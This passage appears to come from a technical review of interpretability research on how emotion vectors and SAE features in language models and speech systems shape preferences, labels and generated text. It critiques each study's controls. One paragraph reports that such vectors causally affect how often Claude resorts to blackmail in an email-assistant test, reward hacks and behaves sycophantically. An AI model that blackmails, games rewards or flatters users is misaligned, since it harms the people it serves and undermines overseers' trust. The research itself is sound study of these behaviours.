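Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether emotion vectors affect what Claude says it prefers. They wrote 64 activities of eight kinds, including helpful, social, neutral, aversive and unsafe ones. For each of the 4,032 ordered pairs, they asked Claude to choose between the two activities, labelled A and B, and compared the logits of the two letters. Using both orders meant that each activity appeared equally often in each position.

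They then converted the choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583.

In a separate prompt, the researchers asked Claude how it would feel about each activity and measured how strongly the emotion vectors were active on the words describing that activity. Across the 64 activities, the activation of the "blissful" vector had a correlation of 0.71 with the Elo score, and that of the "hostile" vector had a correlation of −0.74.

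To test causation, the researchers split the activities into two halves and steered the model only on the words of the activities in one half. They used 35 emotion vectors, one at a time, at a strength of 0.5 in the middle layers. The "blissful" vector raised the Elo scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, an activity evenly matched with another would win about 77% of the time after gaining 212 points, and about 15% after losing 303. These effects are large, but small compared with the 1,882-point gap between being trusted and committing fraud.

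Across the 35 vectors, the steering effect correlated at 0.85 with how well the vector's reading had predicted preferences. This is good evidence that the vectors influence preferences causally, because simply disturbing the model would not raise the scores with some vectors and lower them with others in line with the earlier readings.

The correlation is weak evidence that each emotion has its own influence, because valence alone could produce it. Suppose the vectors came in two equal groups, with pleasant ones averaging +1 on both measures and unpleasant ones −1. If the two measures varied independently within each group, with a standard deviation of 0.42, the overall correlation would still be 0.85. The researchers also chose their vectors to cover both positive and negative correlations with preference, which favours a high overall figure. "Blissful" and "hostile" have opposite valence,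 so comparing them can't separate the effect of hostility from that of other unpleasant emotions.

Sofroniew and colleagues report that the vectors also causally affect how often Claude resorts to blackmail, exploits a task's reward instead of doing the task properly (reward hacking) and tells users what they want to hear (sycophancy). The "desperate" vector was active in the email-assistant test, but attributing blackmail to desperation in particular would require comparing this vector with another unpleasant, high-arousal one, such as "afraid", at the same strength. Comparing it with "calm" would not be enough, because the two differ in both valence and arousal.

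### Removing emotion directions from two small models

Steering leaves open whether a model needs its emotion directions. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* tests this by removing them from two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, while they label texts as positive or negative. The researchers remove all eight emotion vectors together. The vectors sum to zero, so they span only seven dimensions. If the columns of $\mathbf{Q}$ are seven perpendicular directions that span this space, the new activation is

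$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \beta\,\mathbf{Q}\mathbf{Q}^{\top}\mathbf{x}$$

where $\beta$ is the fraction removed. With $\beta = 1$, nothing remains in the emotion space.

As a control, the researchers remove seven random dimensions. Activations have a much larger component in the emotion space than in a random one, so removing the emotion component changes them more. The change is 4.66% of the activation's squared length in the smaller model and 8.10% in the larger one, compared with 0.77% and 0.35% for the random dimensions. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers lower $\beta$ for each text until both removals change the activations equally. The table shows accuracy on 600 tweets.

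| Removed | 0.5B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.17% | 87.50% |
| Seven random dimensions | 86.39% | 87.04% |
| The whole emotion space | 77.83% | 77.83% |
| Part of the emotion space, matched to random | 84.00% | 85.94% |

With matching, the loss from removing emotion is 4 times as large as the random loss in the smaller model and about 3 times as large in the larger one. The extra loss is roughly 14 tweets out of 600 in the smaller model and 7 in the larger one. Without matching, the loss from removing emotion looks 12 to 21 times as large as the random loss.

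The matched test has the opposite weakness, because it leaves most of the emotion component in place. The size of the change grows with the square of $\beta$, so the figures above imply that $\beta$ was only about 0.4 in the smaller model and 0.2 in the larger one. The test therefore compares damage per unit of disturbance and understates how much removing these directions completely would damage the models.

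The effects on tweets are statistically significant after a correction for testing eight effects at once, though only barely for the larger model, and stricter confidence intervals include zero. On sentences from film reviews, the extra losses are 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither is significant after the correction. The evidence that removing emotion directions does extra damage is therefore reasonable for tweets and weak elsewhere.

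Even on tweets, the loss may come mainly from removing information about sentiment rather than about specific emotions. The researchers also computed a sentiment direction from labelled positive and negative tweets. Removing the emotion space removes 59% of this direction's squared length in the smaller model and 57% in the larger one, compared with about 1% or less for a random space. The researchers therefore say that their results don't establish a "uniquely emotional mechanism". A sharper test would be to remove the sentiment direction first and then see whether removing the rest of the emotion space causes any further loss.

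In the same study, the researchers also steered the models with a valence direction. They computed it by subtracting the average of the four unpleasant emotion vectors from the average of the four pleasant ones, after cleaning the vectors with neutral text. They added or subtracted this direction, scaled to 5% of the activation's length. On tweets, this shifted the log odds of the answer "positive" by 0.39 in the smaller model and 1.21 in the larger one, about twice the effect of the strongest of 50 random directions. A direction computed from sentiment labels shifted them only slightly more, by 0.40 and 1.31.

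Without the cleaning step, the valence direction shifted the log odds by 0.11 and 0.28, less than the best random direction did. At the layers used, one component accounts for more than 99% of the variation in neutral text. Because this component varies so much, a slight bias towards it can make a raw vector point mostly along it, so most of the push does not go towards changing valence.

Each emotion vector moved the answer the expected way. Joy shifted it by 0.37 and 1.07, and sadness by −0.40 and −0.82. But with only two possible answers, anger, fear, disgust and sadness all have the same expected effect. Testing whether their vectors have distinct effects requires an outcome that differs between these emotions.

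### Removing and inducing one emotion at a time

The ablation and patching tests by Shu and colleagues have six possible answers, one for each basic emotion. The *flip-away rate* is the share of correct answers for an emotion that change after ablation. The *flip-to-target rate* is the share of texts about other emotions for which the answer changes to the copied emotion after patching. The table ranks the emotions by their highest rate at any layer.

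| | Highest rate | Second highest | Second lowest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the emotion (flip-away) | Fear | Joy | Surprise | Disgust |
| Inducing the emotion (flip-to-target) | Fear | Sadness | Joy | Disgust |

Fear and disgust are at opposite ends in both tests, but the other emotions show why it is worth running both. Joy, for example, is easy to remove but hard to induce. It is hard to induce because most of the texts that receive the joy features are about unpleasant emotions, whose features stay active and compete strongly with those for joy. It may be easy to remove because the features for joy and surprise tend to be active together (correlation 0.30), so "surprise" can replace it.

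Ablating a single surprise feature lowers the logit for "surprise" about as much as ablating a fear feature lowers the logit for "fear", yet it is hard to make the models stop answering "surprise". Shu and colleagues suggest that surprise depends less on any one set of features. Correct answers of "surprise" may also start with a larger lead. If "surprise" leads the next answer by three units and ablation lowers it by two, the model still answers "surprise", but a lead of one would disappear. The models recognise surprise poorly, so the cases they get right may be unusually clear.

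Patching disgust features into another text often makes the models answer "anger". If these features represented only unpleasantness, the answers should be spread over anger, fear and sadness. The concentration on anger suggests that the features represent something narrower than unpleasantness but broader than disgust. But the researchers mention that the models generally tend to choose anger over disgust, which might also explain the result. The flip rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

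The fear result is better evidence that features can be specific to one emotion, because copying fear features mostly produces "fear" and not anger, disgust or sadness, which are also negative. But late features may partly represent the answer word, and Shu and colleagues selected features whose effects were concentrated on one emotion, which guaranteed some specificity. They also don't describe a control that ablates the same number of random features, although general disruption to the model would be unlikely to explain the differences between emotions by itself.

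Another test of specificity is to amplify the features for one emotion and measure the effect on the others. In Gemma 2 9B, multiplying the disgust features at layer 34 by eight raised the F1 score for disgust from 0.44 to 0.69, and the average for the other emotions rose slightly, from 0.63 to 0.68. Doing the same with the surprise features lowered the score for surprise from 0.34 to 0.21 and the average for the others from 0.63 to 0.48. The surprise features are weakly active on many texts about other emotions, and amplifying them there makes the model answer "surprise" when it shouldn't. So features chosen for their specific effect on one answer can still respond to texts about several emotions.

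### Emotion circuits

Choosing a label is a narrow kind of behaviour. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* tests whether a small set of components can make a model write with a chosen emotion. A *circuit* here is a collection of neurons and attention heads, spread over the layers, that together produce an effect. (Attention heads are the units that copy information between tokens.)

The researchers began with 480 everyday events, made from 160 neutral scenarios that each had a good, a neutral and a bad outcome. They avoided emotion words in the events. They instructed Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to reply to each event in each of six emotions, with a system prompt such as "Always reply in anger." For each event, they took the activations at the last token of the prompt and subtracted the average over the six versions. They then averaged these differences over all events to get a direction for each emotion at each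 layer.

The scenario and outcome largely cancel out because they are the same in all six versions, but the effect of the instruction remains. A direction computed this way may therefore represent being told to sound angry as much as anger itself. Consistent with this, a probe separates the six emotions perfectly at the first layer, where the model can have done little more than copy the emotion word from the instruction.

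To choose neurons, the researchers scored each one by how much it adds to the emotion direction. If neuron $j$ has activation $g_j$ and adds a multiple of the vector $\mathbf{w}_j$ to the residual stream, its contribution to emotion $e$ is

$$c_{j,e} = g_j\,(\mathbf{w}_j\cdot\mathbf{v}_e)$$

A neuron scores highly only if it is active and its vector points along the emotion direction. This calculation is too simple for attention heads, so the researchers switched off one head at a time and ranked the heads by how much this reduced the projection onto the emotion direction.

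To decide how many components to take from each layer, they then pushed the activations slightly towards the emotion at one sublayer at a time (each layer has an attention sublayer and a neuron sublayer) and measured how far the final activation moved towards that emotion. They gave every sublayer a minimum number of components in the circuit and assigned the rest to the most influential sublayers. With 56 sublayers and an average of ten components each, a circuit has about 560 components.

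Circuits for different emotions share few neurons (average overlap 0.06) but many attention heads (0.45). The researchers conclude that the neurons are specific to particular emotions, while the heads carry emotional information in general. The method may exaggerate how specific the neurons are, because it subtracts the average over the six emotions, so neurons that contribute equally to all six can't rank highly for any of them.

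Random controls support the choice of neurons more strongly than the choice of heads. In Qwen2.5-7B, switching off the top two neurons per layer lowered the emotion score by between 71 (fear) and 200 (disgust), compared with 0.3 for random neurons. Switching off the top head in each layer lowered the score by 79 for happiness and 62 for sadness, but switching off a random head in each layer lowered the score by 129. For every emotion except surprise, the chosen heads lowered the score more than random ones only when the researchers switched off more than one per layer.

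To control the model's writing, the researchers removed the emotion instruction and increased the activity of the circuit's components at the last token of the prompt. They compared this method with ordinary steering and with prompting on 480 new events. The table gives the percentage of replies that matched the intended emotion.

| Emotion | Llama: prompt | Llama: steering | Llama: circuit | Qwen: prompt | Qwen: steering | Qwen: circuit |
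|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 100.0 | 93.3 | 98.1 | 95.8 | 0.6 | 18.3 |
| Disgust | 99.4 | 93.8 | 100.0 | 88.3 | 3.7 | 100.0 |
| Fear | 99.6 | 96.9 | 100.0 | 93.5 | 0.0 | 40.6 |
| Happiness | 97.5 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 90.8 | 93.3 | 86.7 |
| Sadness | 99.8 | 96.0 | 100.0 | 87.3 | 4.9 | 56.7 |
| Surprise | 97.5 | 67.7 | 100.0 | 94.2 | 92.6 | 94.8 |
| Average | 99.0 | 91.2 | 99.7 | 91.7 | 32.5 | 66.2 |

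In Llama, the circuits score 99.65% and prompting scores 98.96%, a difference of about 20 replies out of 2,880. The circuits' advantage over steering is larger and comes mostly from the results for surprise. But the circuits and steering didn't change the model's activations by the same amount. Steering added a vector about 14% as long as the activation at each of ten layers, while the circuits changed components throughout the model, so the circuits may have scored higher partly because they made a larger change.

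The results don't carry over well to Qwen, where the circuits average 66% even at double strength, far below prompting. The researchers think steering fails for unpleasant emotions because safety training might make a model resist expressing them. This can't be the whole explanation, because the disgust circuit succeeds every time and prompting works for all six emotions.

In Qwen, how often a circuit works depends heavily on the type of event. The sadness circuit works for 96% of events with a bad outcome but only 32% of those with a good one, whereas the happiness circuit works for 60% of events with a bad outcome and 100% of those with a good one. So a circuit works more often when the valence of the situation already matches its emotion. The exception is the disgust circuit, which works for 100% of events with each of the three kinds of outcome.

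A language model was given the name of the intended emotion and judged only whether each reply's style matched it. A reply that was equally angry and disgusted could count as a success for either the anger or the disgust circuit. High scores therefore show that the circuits produce the intended emotion, but they don't measure how much of the other emotions the circuits also produce.

### What human readers notice

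Rating every text for all six emotions would reveal such mixtures. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) did this with 190 human readers in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*. They computed emotion vectors from Reddit comments by averaging, then added them at every layer of an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 8B, which they chose because it responded best to steering. Each reader saw the replies to one of 19 prompts, steered towards six emotions at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35, and rated each reply for every emotion on a scale from 0 to 7.

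| Intended emotion | Rating without steering | Rating at strength 0.35 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 | +4.11 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 | +3.95 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 | +2.19 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 | +2.19 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 | +1.26 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 | −0.29 |

Steering made five of the six emotions more noticeable. Joy had less room to rise because the model's replies already sounded fairly joyful without steering, and its rating peaked at 4.63 before the highest steering strength. Surprise didn't rise. A shortage of examples can't explain this, since the surprise vector came from 5,839 comments, while fear rose with a vector from only 814. Readers also disagreed about surprise much more than about the other emotions.

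The ranking is uncertain because the vectors may not have been applied at equal strength. Diallo and colleagues multiply each vector by the same number, but their formula doesn't first scale the vectors to the same length. If the disgust vector is longer than the anger vector, it changes the model's activations more at the same multiplier. The replies also became less comprehensible above a strength of about 0.15, so the ratings at 0.35 come from partly degraded text.

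Steering towards one unpleasant emotion often raised others too. Texts steered towards anger also seemed more disgusted and sad, and slightly more fearful. Steering towards disgust raised anger, and steering towards fear raised sadness. An automatic classifier even scored texts steered towards anger mostly as disgust. Its disgust score rose from 0.2 to just over 0.5, while its anger score rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2.

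Diallo and colleagues attribute the mixed ratings to how people perceive emotions, which often overlap. They may well be right, since a reader could also find ordinary angry writing somewhat disgusted. But a vector that mixes anger with general unpleasantness would also produce mixed ratings. Asking readers to rate angry texts written by people would help separate the two explanations. If those texts also scored high on disgust and sadness, the overlap would come from the readers' judgement or from anger itself rather than from the vector.

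### More than positive or negative?

Valence alone can account for the results on preferences and sentiment, but not for the human ratings. If the vectors for fear, disgust, anger and sadness pushed the model only towards unpleasantness, all four should produce the same mixture of ratings. But the fear vector also raises ratings of sadness, and the disgust vector also raises ratings of anger. A difference in arousal wouldn't explain why fear is paired with sadness, because fear is closer to anger in arousal.

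The evidence that an emotion has its own influence on behaviour is strongest for fear. Its features are the easiest to remove and to induce when models label emotions, and its vector has one of the largest effects on human ratings. These results come from different methods, different versions of Llama and several Gemma models, so a flaw in one study is unlikely to explain them all.

Anger and disgust are much harder to separate, and which of the two dominates seems to depend on the task. When models label emotions, disgust features tend to produce the label "anger", but when a model writes, the anger vector tends to produce text that a classifier labels as disgusted. Differences in the data may contribute to this reversal, since the labelling study used people's accounts of their own experiences and the writing study took its vectors from Reddit comments, where anger often comes with contempt.

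A more decisive experiment would remove valence and arousal from the anger and fear vectors, scale the remainders to the same length, and use them to steer a model as it writes what a character does next. The anger vector should make the character more likely to attack, and the fear vector more likely to flee. If both vectors had the same effect on these choices, labelling them separately would add little to an explanation of the model's behaviour.

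## Combining emotion features

Adding two emotion vectors to the same activation changes the readings for both emotions, by amounts that depend on how similar the vectors are. Let $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ be the directions for two emotions, each of length 1, and let $c$ be their cosine similarity. If a researcher adds one unit of each, the reading for the first emotion rises by

$$\mathbf{a}\cdot(\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}) = 1 + c$$

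The reading for the second emotion rises by the same amount, and the sum has length $\sqrt{2+2c}$.

| Cosine similarity | Rise in each reading | Length of the sum | Dose of each that raises both readings by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.79 | 0.625 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

If the fear and anxiety vectors have a similarity of 0.6, adding a dose of 1 of each raises the anxiety reading by 1.6, with 1 from the anxiety vector and 0.6 from the fear vector, because the two vectors share a component. If joy and sadness have a similarity of −0.5, the sadness vector cancels half of what the joy vector adds to the joy reading. Raising both readings by 1 then takes a dose of 2 each, more than three times the dose needed for fear and anxiety. At a similarity of −1, no equal doses would work, since the two vectors would cancel completely.

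This arithmetic is exact only at the layer where the researcher adds the vectors. Later layers apply nonlinear functions to the sum, so the model's text may not match the readings.

### Removing the shared part

A researcher can prevent the overshoot by subtracting each vector's component along the other, which gives $\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} - c\,\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{b}' = \mathbf{b} - c\,\mathbf{a}$. With a similarity of 0.6, each cleaned vector has length 0.8. Adding the cleaned fear vector raises the fear reading by 0.64 and leaves the anxiety reading unchanged, so the researcher can set the two readings independently.

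The cleaned vectors are not at right angles to each other, though. Their cosine similarity is −0.6, because each has some of the other emotion subtracted from it. If the researcher scales both to length 1, adds them together and reads with them too, they partly cancel and each reading rises by only 0.4. To avoid both this cancellation and the earlier overshoot, the researcher has to steer with the cleaned vectors and read with the original ones.

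A small project posted on an online forum applied this cleaning to seven vectors in Qwen3-14B, for joy, love, sadness, surprise, disgust, fear and anger. It removed from each vector everything that lay along the other six, then coloured each token the model wrote by the cleaned vector that matched it best. If all seven original vectors had a similarity of 0.6 with one another, each cleaned vector would keep about 68% of its length, and any two would have a similarity of −0.15. With more emotions, the negative similarity is therefore weaker, but each vector loses more of its length.

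The project took each emotion's reading at the layer where its cleaned vector was longest, so the colours compare readings from different layers. The project didn't steer with the vectors, so we don't know whether the cleaned anger vector still makes the model write angrily. It may not, since cleaning removes most of the unpleasantness that anger shares with fear, disgust and sadness. Cleaning also shortens the vector, so errors from the small number of example texts make up a larger part of it.

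### Building one emotion from many features

Emotion vectors from averaging come in one piece, but a researcher can also assemble an emotion from SAE features. Wu and colleagues did this in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, starting from people's word associations. For each of 26 emotions, they took up to ten words that people associate with its name and whose SAE features most resembled those of the name itself. They then used a matrix factorisation to pick out the features that contributed most to these words, and added up the directions of those features:

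$$\mathbf{q}_e = \mathbf{d}_{i_1} + \mathbf{d}_{i_2} + \dots + \mathbf{d}_{i_F}$$

Every chosen feature has equal weight, no matter how strongly the words activate it. For the six basic emotions, the number of features $F$ averaged 40 in Gemma and about 4 in Llama.

The tenfold difference in the number of features doesn't show that emotions are ten times as spread out in Gemma, because the SAEs came from different layers and had different sizes, and Wu and colleagues tuned the number of features separately for each emotion. Feature splitting can't explain the difference. The Llama SAE had eight times as many features as the Gemma one, so if splitting were the cause, more features should have been needed for Llama than for Gemma.

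The number of features also affects how far adding their sum shifts the activations. If $F$ directions have length 1 and an average pairwise similarity of $\bar{c}$, their sum has length $\sqrt{F + F(F-1)\,\bar{c}}$. A slight overlap between directions therefore matters more when there are more of them. Raising the average similarity from 0 to 0.1 increases the length from 2 to 2.3 for four directions, and from 6.3 to 14 for forty.

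Wu and colleagues tested whether the features match human perception by using them to predict people's ratings of valence and arousal for 13,915 English words and 11,310 Chinese words. Features that emotion words activate in both languages predicted the ratings about as well as the complete SAE, while features that these words activate in neither language did significantly worse. Predictions were better for valence than for arousal, and better within a language than across languages.

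The comparison is a weaker test than it sounds. In the main Gemma SAE, the English emotion words activate 8,249 of the 16,384 features, about half, so many of these features are probably not about emotion. Features that none of the words activate may predict poorly only because they respond to few single words of any kind. A fairer control would be a random set of features that are active as often as the ones the emotion words activate.

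Wu and colleagues then steered both models while they wrote a sentence around each of 400 neutral words. A classifier's score for the intended emotion rose steadily with steering strength for all six emotions, and its scores for the other emotions generally fell. Some of this fall is automatic if the classifier's scores must add up to a fixed total. In a second test, Gemma answered questions designed to evoke a different emotion from the one being added. It called a moving painting an insult when steered towards anger. Its answer about a product selling out showed little amusement when steered towards that emotion, saying that it was disappointed but trying to stay optimistic.

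Neither test compares the sum with a single averaged vector, so the benefit of combining features is unclear. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for speech in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*. They used IndexTTS2, in which a language model turns text into codes for sounds and another module turns the codes into audio. They trained an SAE on the language model's activations and looked for features that were active more often in emotional speech than in neutral speech with the same words and speaker. For each emotion, they added the six best features with equal weights.

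The table shows how similar the steered speech is to real emotional recordings, according to an emotion-recognition model. The last column shows how accurately the speech conveyed the intended emotion, as rated by 20 listeners on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Added to neutral speech | Anger | Happiness | Sadness | Listeners' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six chosen features | 0.912 | 0.885 | 0.880 | 3.22 |
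| One averaged vector | 0.910 | 0.879 | 0.876 | 3.10 |
| Six random features | 0.892 | 0.813 | 0.858 | 1.82 |

Six features do about as well as the averaged vector, and the small differences between them could be due to chance. The automatic scores for random features are surprisingly high, but listeners clearly heard the difference.

The features may not represent particular emotions. Du and colleagues chose them by comparing each emotion only with neutral speech, so a feature for a raised voice could be chosen for both anger and happiness. One feature they examined closely raised pitch by 23 Hz and increased loudness, but had no significant effect on duration. Angry speech might combine such features, none specific to anger.

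A sum of features with fixed weights is a single direction, however many features it includes. Anger could therefore have its own direction in this system even without its own feature. The separate features matter only if they vary independently, for example if some angry speakers raise their pitch and others only their volume. The averaged vector would then describe a typical angry voice, while the features would also describe how angry voices differ from it.

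### Joy and adoration in Llama

After failing to find single features that produced joy or adoration in Llama 3.1 8B, Presa and Oliveira tried five combinations of features for each emotion. The best one for joy added the feature for excitement, at strength 8, to a feature that makes the model's writing reverent and grateful, at strength 4.5. Five judges read three scenes each, and in all 15 judgements the primary emotion was joy, not adoration. The result held at two higher pairs of strengths.

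Neither feature alone, at the same strength, had the same effect as the combination. The excitement feature produced excitement, and the other produced a reverent tone. If the two directions are at right angles, the combined vector has length 9.2, only 15% more than the excitement vector alone, so extra strength probably doesn't explain the change.

Presa and Oliveira conclude that joy emerges only when the two features occur together. But when judges answer yes or no, simple addition could produce the same result. Suppose a judge calls a scene joyful once its joyfulness reaches 5, and each feature contributes 3. Neither is enough alone, but together they reach 6. Graded ratings of joy for each feature alone would show whether the features interact or simply add.

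The recipe for adoration used three features: romance at strength 10, the reverent feature at 6, and a feature that makes the model show emotion through physical detail instead of naming it, at 5. It received 12 of 15 judgements for adoration and 3 of 15 for joy. Without the third feature, adoration stayed at 12 but joy rose to 8. Combining features can make steering more specific as well as stronger.

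Whether these emotions need several features depends on what the judges are asked. Presa and Oliveira also had judges choose one label from a list of 15 emotions. Under that test, a single feature associated with an autobiographical voice produced adoration, while the three-feature recipe did so in only one of three scenes. A single feature could also produce joy, but excitement wasn't on the list, so judges may have chosen joy as the nearest label for an excited scene.

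In Gemma 2 9B, a single feature produced joy in 10 of 12 judgements and was also the best candidate for adoration, with 6 of 12. Gemma's SAE may have merged what Llama's split into several features, or the models may represent joy differently. Llama-style combinations of features failed on the Gemma emotions that Presa and Oliveira found hardest to produce. They attribute this to the length of the combined vectors, which often made the text incoherent. Three equally long vectors at right angles add up to a vector 1.7 times as long as each one, so the combined vector can be too long for the model to write coherently even when the individual vectors are not.

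A feature's effect can also depend on the feature it is combined with. Presa and Oliveira added the reverent feature to each of five others and had judges choose one tone for each resulting scene. Only the fear scenes became clearly more contemplative. The sadness and awe scenes already sounded contemplative, which left little room for change, but the anger and horror scenes stayed raw. If the reverent feature always added the same amount of contemplation, the anger and horror scenes should have softened at least a little. This is weak evidence of an interaction between features, because making judges choose one tone could have hidden a small shift.

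### Adjusting many features together

The combinations described so far shift the model's activations by the same amount whatever the text. Multiplying a feature's strength, however, has an effect only when the feature is already active. Shu and colleagues multiplied the strength of either all the disgust features or all the surprise features at one late layer. Averaged over their seven models, the results follow the same pattern as those for Gemma 2 9B.

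Amplifying disgust raised its F1 score from about 0.4 to 0.6 and hardly affected most other emotions, while amplifying surprise lowered nearly all the scores. On a joyful text, for example, the surprise features might contribute 0.5 to the "surprise" logit, and that logit might be 2 below the "joy" logit. Multiplying the features by 8 would add 3.5 to the "surprise" logit and change the model's answer to "surprise". Disgust features cause fewer of these errors, perhaps because the models usually underestimate disgust.

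Giving each feature its own multiplier avoids the problem. Training can strengthen a surprise feature that is active mainly on surprising texts and weaken one that is also active on joyful texts. In the recognition test by Shu and colleagues, most of the learned multipliers stayed near 1, with larger ones for disgust, so the gain came mainly from small adjustments.

They also compared this method with emotion-vector steering. The table gives average F1 scores over the seven models. They did not use the EmoEvent dataset for training.

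| | No change | Emotion-vector steering | Learned multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six emotions | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Disgust | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Surprise | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| EmoEvent | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

Emotion vectors produce most of the improvement for disgust but very little of it for surprise. This makes sense if the models recognise disgust well enough but choose the label too rarely, since a constant push towards "disgust" would then correct most of the errors. A constant push towards "surprise" would help little, because the difficulty there is telling surprising texts from joyful ones, and the push would affect both equally.

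The comparison favours the multipliers on the main data because they were trained directly on the recognition task. On EmoEvent the emotion vectors do slightly better, so part of the multipliers' advantage may come from adapting to the training texts. However, the multipliers do less damage to the models' other abilities, which Shu and colleagues measured with perplexity. Perplexity is higher when a model predicts ordinary text less well. In the assistant version of Gemma 3 4B, the emotion vectors raised it from 34.3 to 61.5, while the multipliers lowered it slightly to 32.9. Neither method made any real difference to perplexity in Llama.

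### Mixed emotions in speech

People often express two emotions at once, as when someone says "I'm fine" in a frustrated voice. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoEmo*, tried to reproduce such mixtures in two speech systems, CosyVoice2 and IndexTTS2. They computed a vector $\mathbf{v}_e$ for each emotion by subtracting the average activation for neutral speech from the average for emotional speech, matching the speaker and, where possible, the words. They then added the vectors with weights that sum to 1:

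$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{mix}} = p_1\mathbf{v}_1 + p_2\mathbf{v}_2 + \dots + p_E\mathbf{v}_E$$

The weights came from the labels that several people gave each recording. If two of three raters heard happiness and one heard sadness, the weights were 2/3 and 1/3. Wang and colleagues steered the system with this mixture and compared the result with the original recording.

Even when the weights sum to 1, the strength of the steering depends on how similar the emotion vectors are. A half-and-half mixture of two vectors of length 1 has length 0.89 if their similarity is 0.6, but only 0.5 if it is −0.5. Adding the mixture raises each emotion's reading by 0.8 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. Bittersweet speech would therefore get much weaker steering than speech that is both angry and disgusted, unless the researcher corrects for the difference. Wang and colleagues also rescale each activation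 to its original length after adding the mixture, so the readings no longer add up exactly even at the steered layer.

To measure success, they used a classifier to estimate how strong each emotion was, then compared its ranking of the emotions with the ranking by raters' votes. The table gives the average rank correlation on acted recordings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

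| | CosyVoice2 | IndexTTS2 |
|---|---|---|
| The system's own emotion control | 0.10 to 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Weighted sum, strength 5 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Both together | 0.30 to 0.32 | 0.40 |

Users can normally set the mixture of emotions with a written instruction in CosyVoice2 and with a built-in setting for each emotion in IndexTTS2. Steering did better than the instructions and about as well as the built-in settings. But even the best correlation is modest, so the steering weights control the proportions only loosely.

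A more useful test of a mixture is to compare it with its strongest emotion alone, at the same vector length. The mixtures came closer to the target recordings than the strongest emotion did alone, which suggests that the weaker emotions contribute something. But the speech still might not sound mixed. Raters who disagree may have heard an ambiguous voice, not one that was happy and sad together. Wang and colleagues asked listeners only how natural the speech sounded, and they leave how people perceive its emotions to future work.

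### Opposite emotions

If joy and sadness had exactly opposite directions in activation space, with a cosine similarity of −1, equal amounts of both would cancel out. A farewell that is equally happy and sad would then have the same reading along that axis as a text with neither emotion, such as a bus timetable. A model that handles mixed emotions well must therefore represent joy and sadness at least partly along separate directions, or represent the mixture in some other way.

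Among Claude's emotion vectors, joy and sadness have a negative similarity, but subtracting the average over all emotions makes some negative values unavoidable. If $K$ emotions are all equally distinct, every pair has a similarity of $-1/(K-1)$ after the subtraction. With six emotions this is −0.2, so a similarity of −0.2 in a study of the six basic emotions is not evidence that two emotions are opposites. With Claude's 171 emotion words it is only −0.006, so the subtraction alone can't explain a strongly negative similarity between two of them.

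Even a cosine similarity near −1 between two emotion directions wouldn't prove that the model represents the emotions as opposites in meaning. The tiny networks that Elhage and colleagues trained stored unrelated concepts in opposite directions, which saved space, when the concepts were seldom active together. Joy and sadness may also seldom appear at full strength in the same sentence, so their directions could be opposite for the same reason.

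An SAE can't represent both ends of an axis with one feature, because a feature's strength is never negative. Even if the model represents joy and sadness as opposite ends of a single axis, the SAE needs a separate feature for each. So researchers can't infer much from separate features about whether two emotions have opposite directions, and would have to compare the features' directions.

Subtracting an emotion is a more direct test. Du and colleagues took speech with a strong emotion and subtracted the six features for that emotion. This removed anger fairly well. The result had a similarity of 0.939 to neutral speech, compared with 0.915 after subtracting the averaged vector and 0.841 after subtracting random features. For sadness, the chosen features did about as well as random ones (0.941 and 0.939). But they compared the results only with neutral speech, so we can't tell whether subtracting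 more would have produced calm, happiness or just distorted speech.

They also found that positive steering with one feature made the voice brighter, and negative steering generally made it duller. Brightness can reverse in this way even if the emotion it helps to express has no opposite.

### Steering at several layers

Many steering experiments add a vector at more than one layer, and the additions accumulate in the residual stream. If a researcher adds a vector of length 1 at each of ten layers and nothing cancels it, the total has length 10 if the vectors all point in the same direction and about 3.2 if they are all at right angles to each other. The total steering strength therefore depends on how much an emotion's direction changes from layer to layer, which is still largely unknown for individual emotions.

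The layers between the steered ones also affect the signal. A layer may respond to an anger signal by adding more anger, so that the next steering step builds on an amplified signal, or it may correct unusual activations and remove part of what was added earlier. Diallo and colleagues steered Llama at every layer, and *Do LLMs "Feel"?* at ten layers, but neither result shows how much each layer contributed.

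Wang and colleagues measured how accurately a linear probe could tell emotions apart at each layer, then steered at each layer separately. In CosyVoice2, steering tended to work better at layers where the probe was more accurate, with a correlation of 0.51. Layers 17 and 14 had the strongest effects. The team then steered at the best one to five layers together and chose two for CosyVoice2 and three for IndexTTS2, as a compromise between emotional control and intelligible speech.

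More steering is therefore not always better. Steering the language model and the audio module together also gave worse results than steering the language model alone. These are speech systems, and the researchers steered the outputs of attention sublayers with a separate vector for each layer, so the best number of layers may differ for text models.

### A test of additivity

Two emotions combine predictably if the effect of adding both equals the sum of their separate effects. To test this, a researcher would measure the same outcome four times: without steering ($y_0$), with anger alone ($y_A$), with sadness alone ($y_S$) and with both ($y_{AS}$). The interaction is

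$$I = y_{AS} - y_A - y_S + y_0$$

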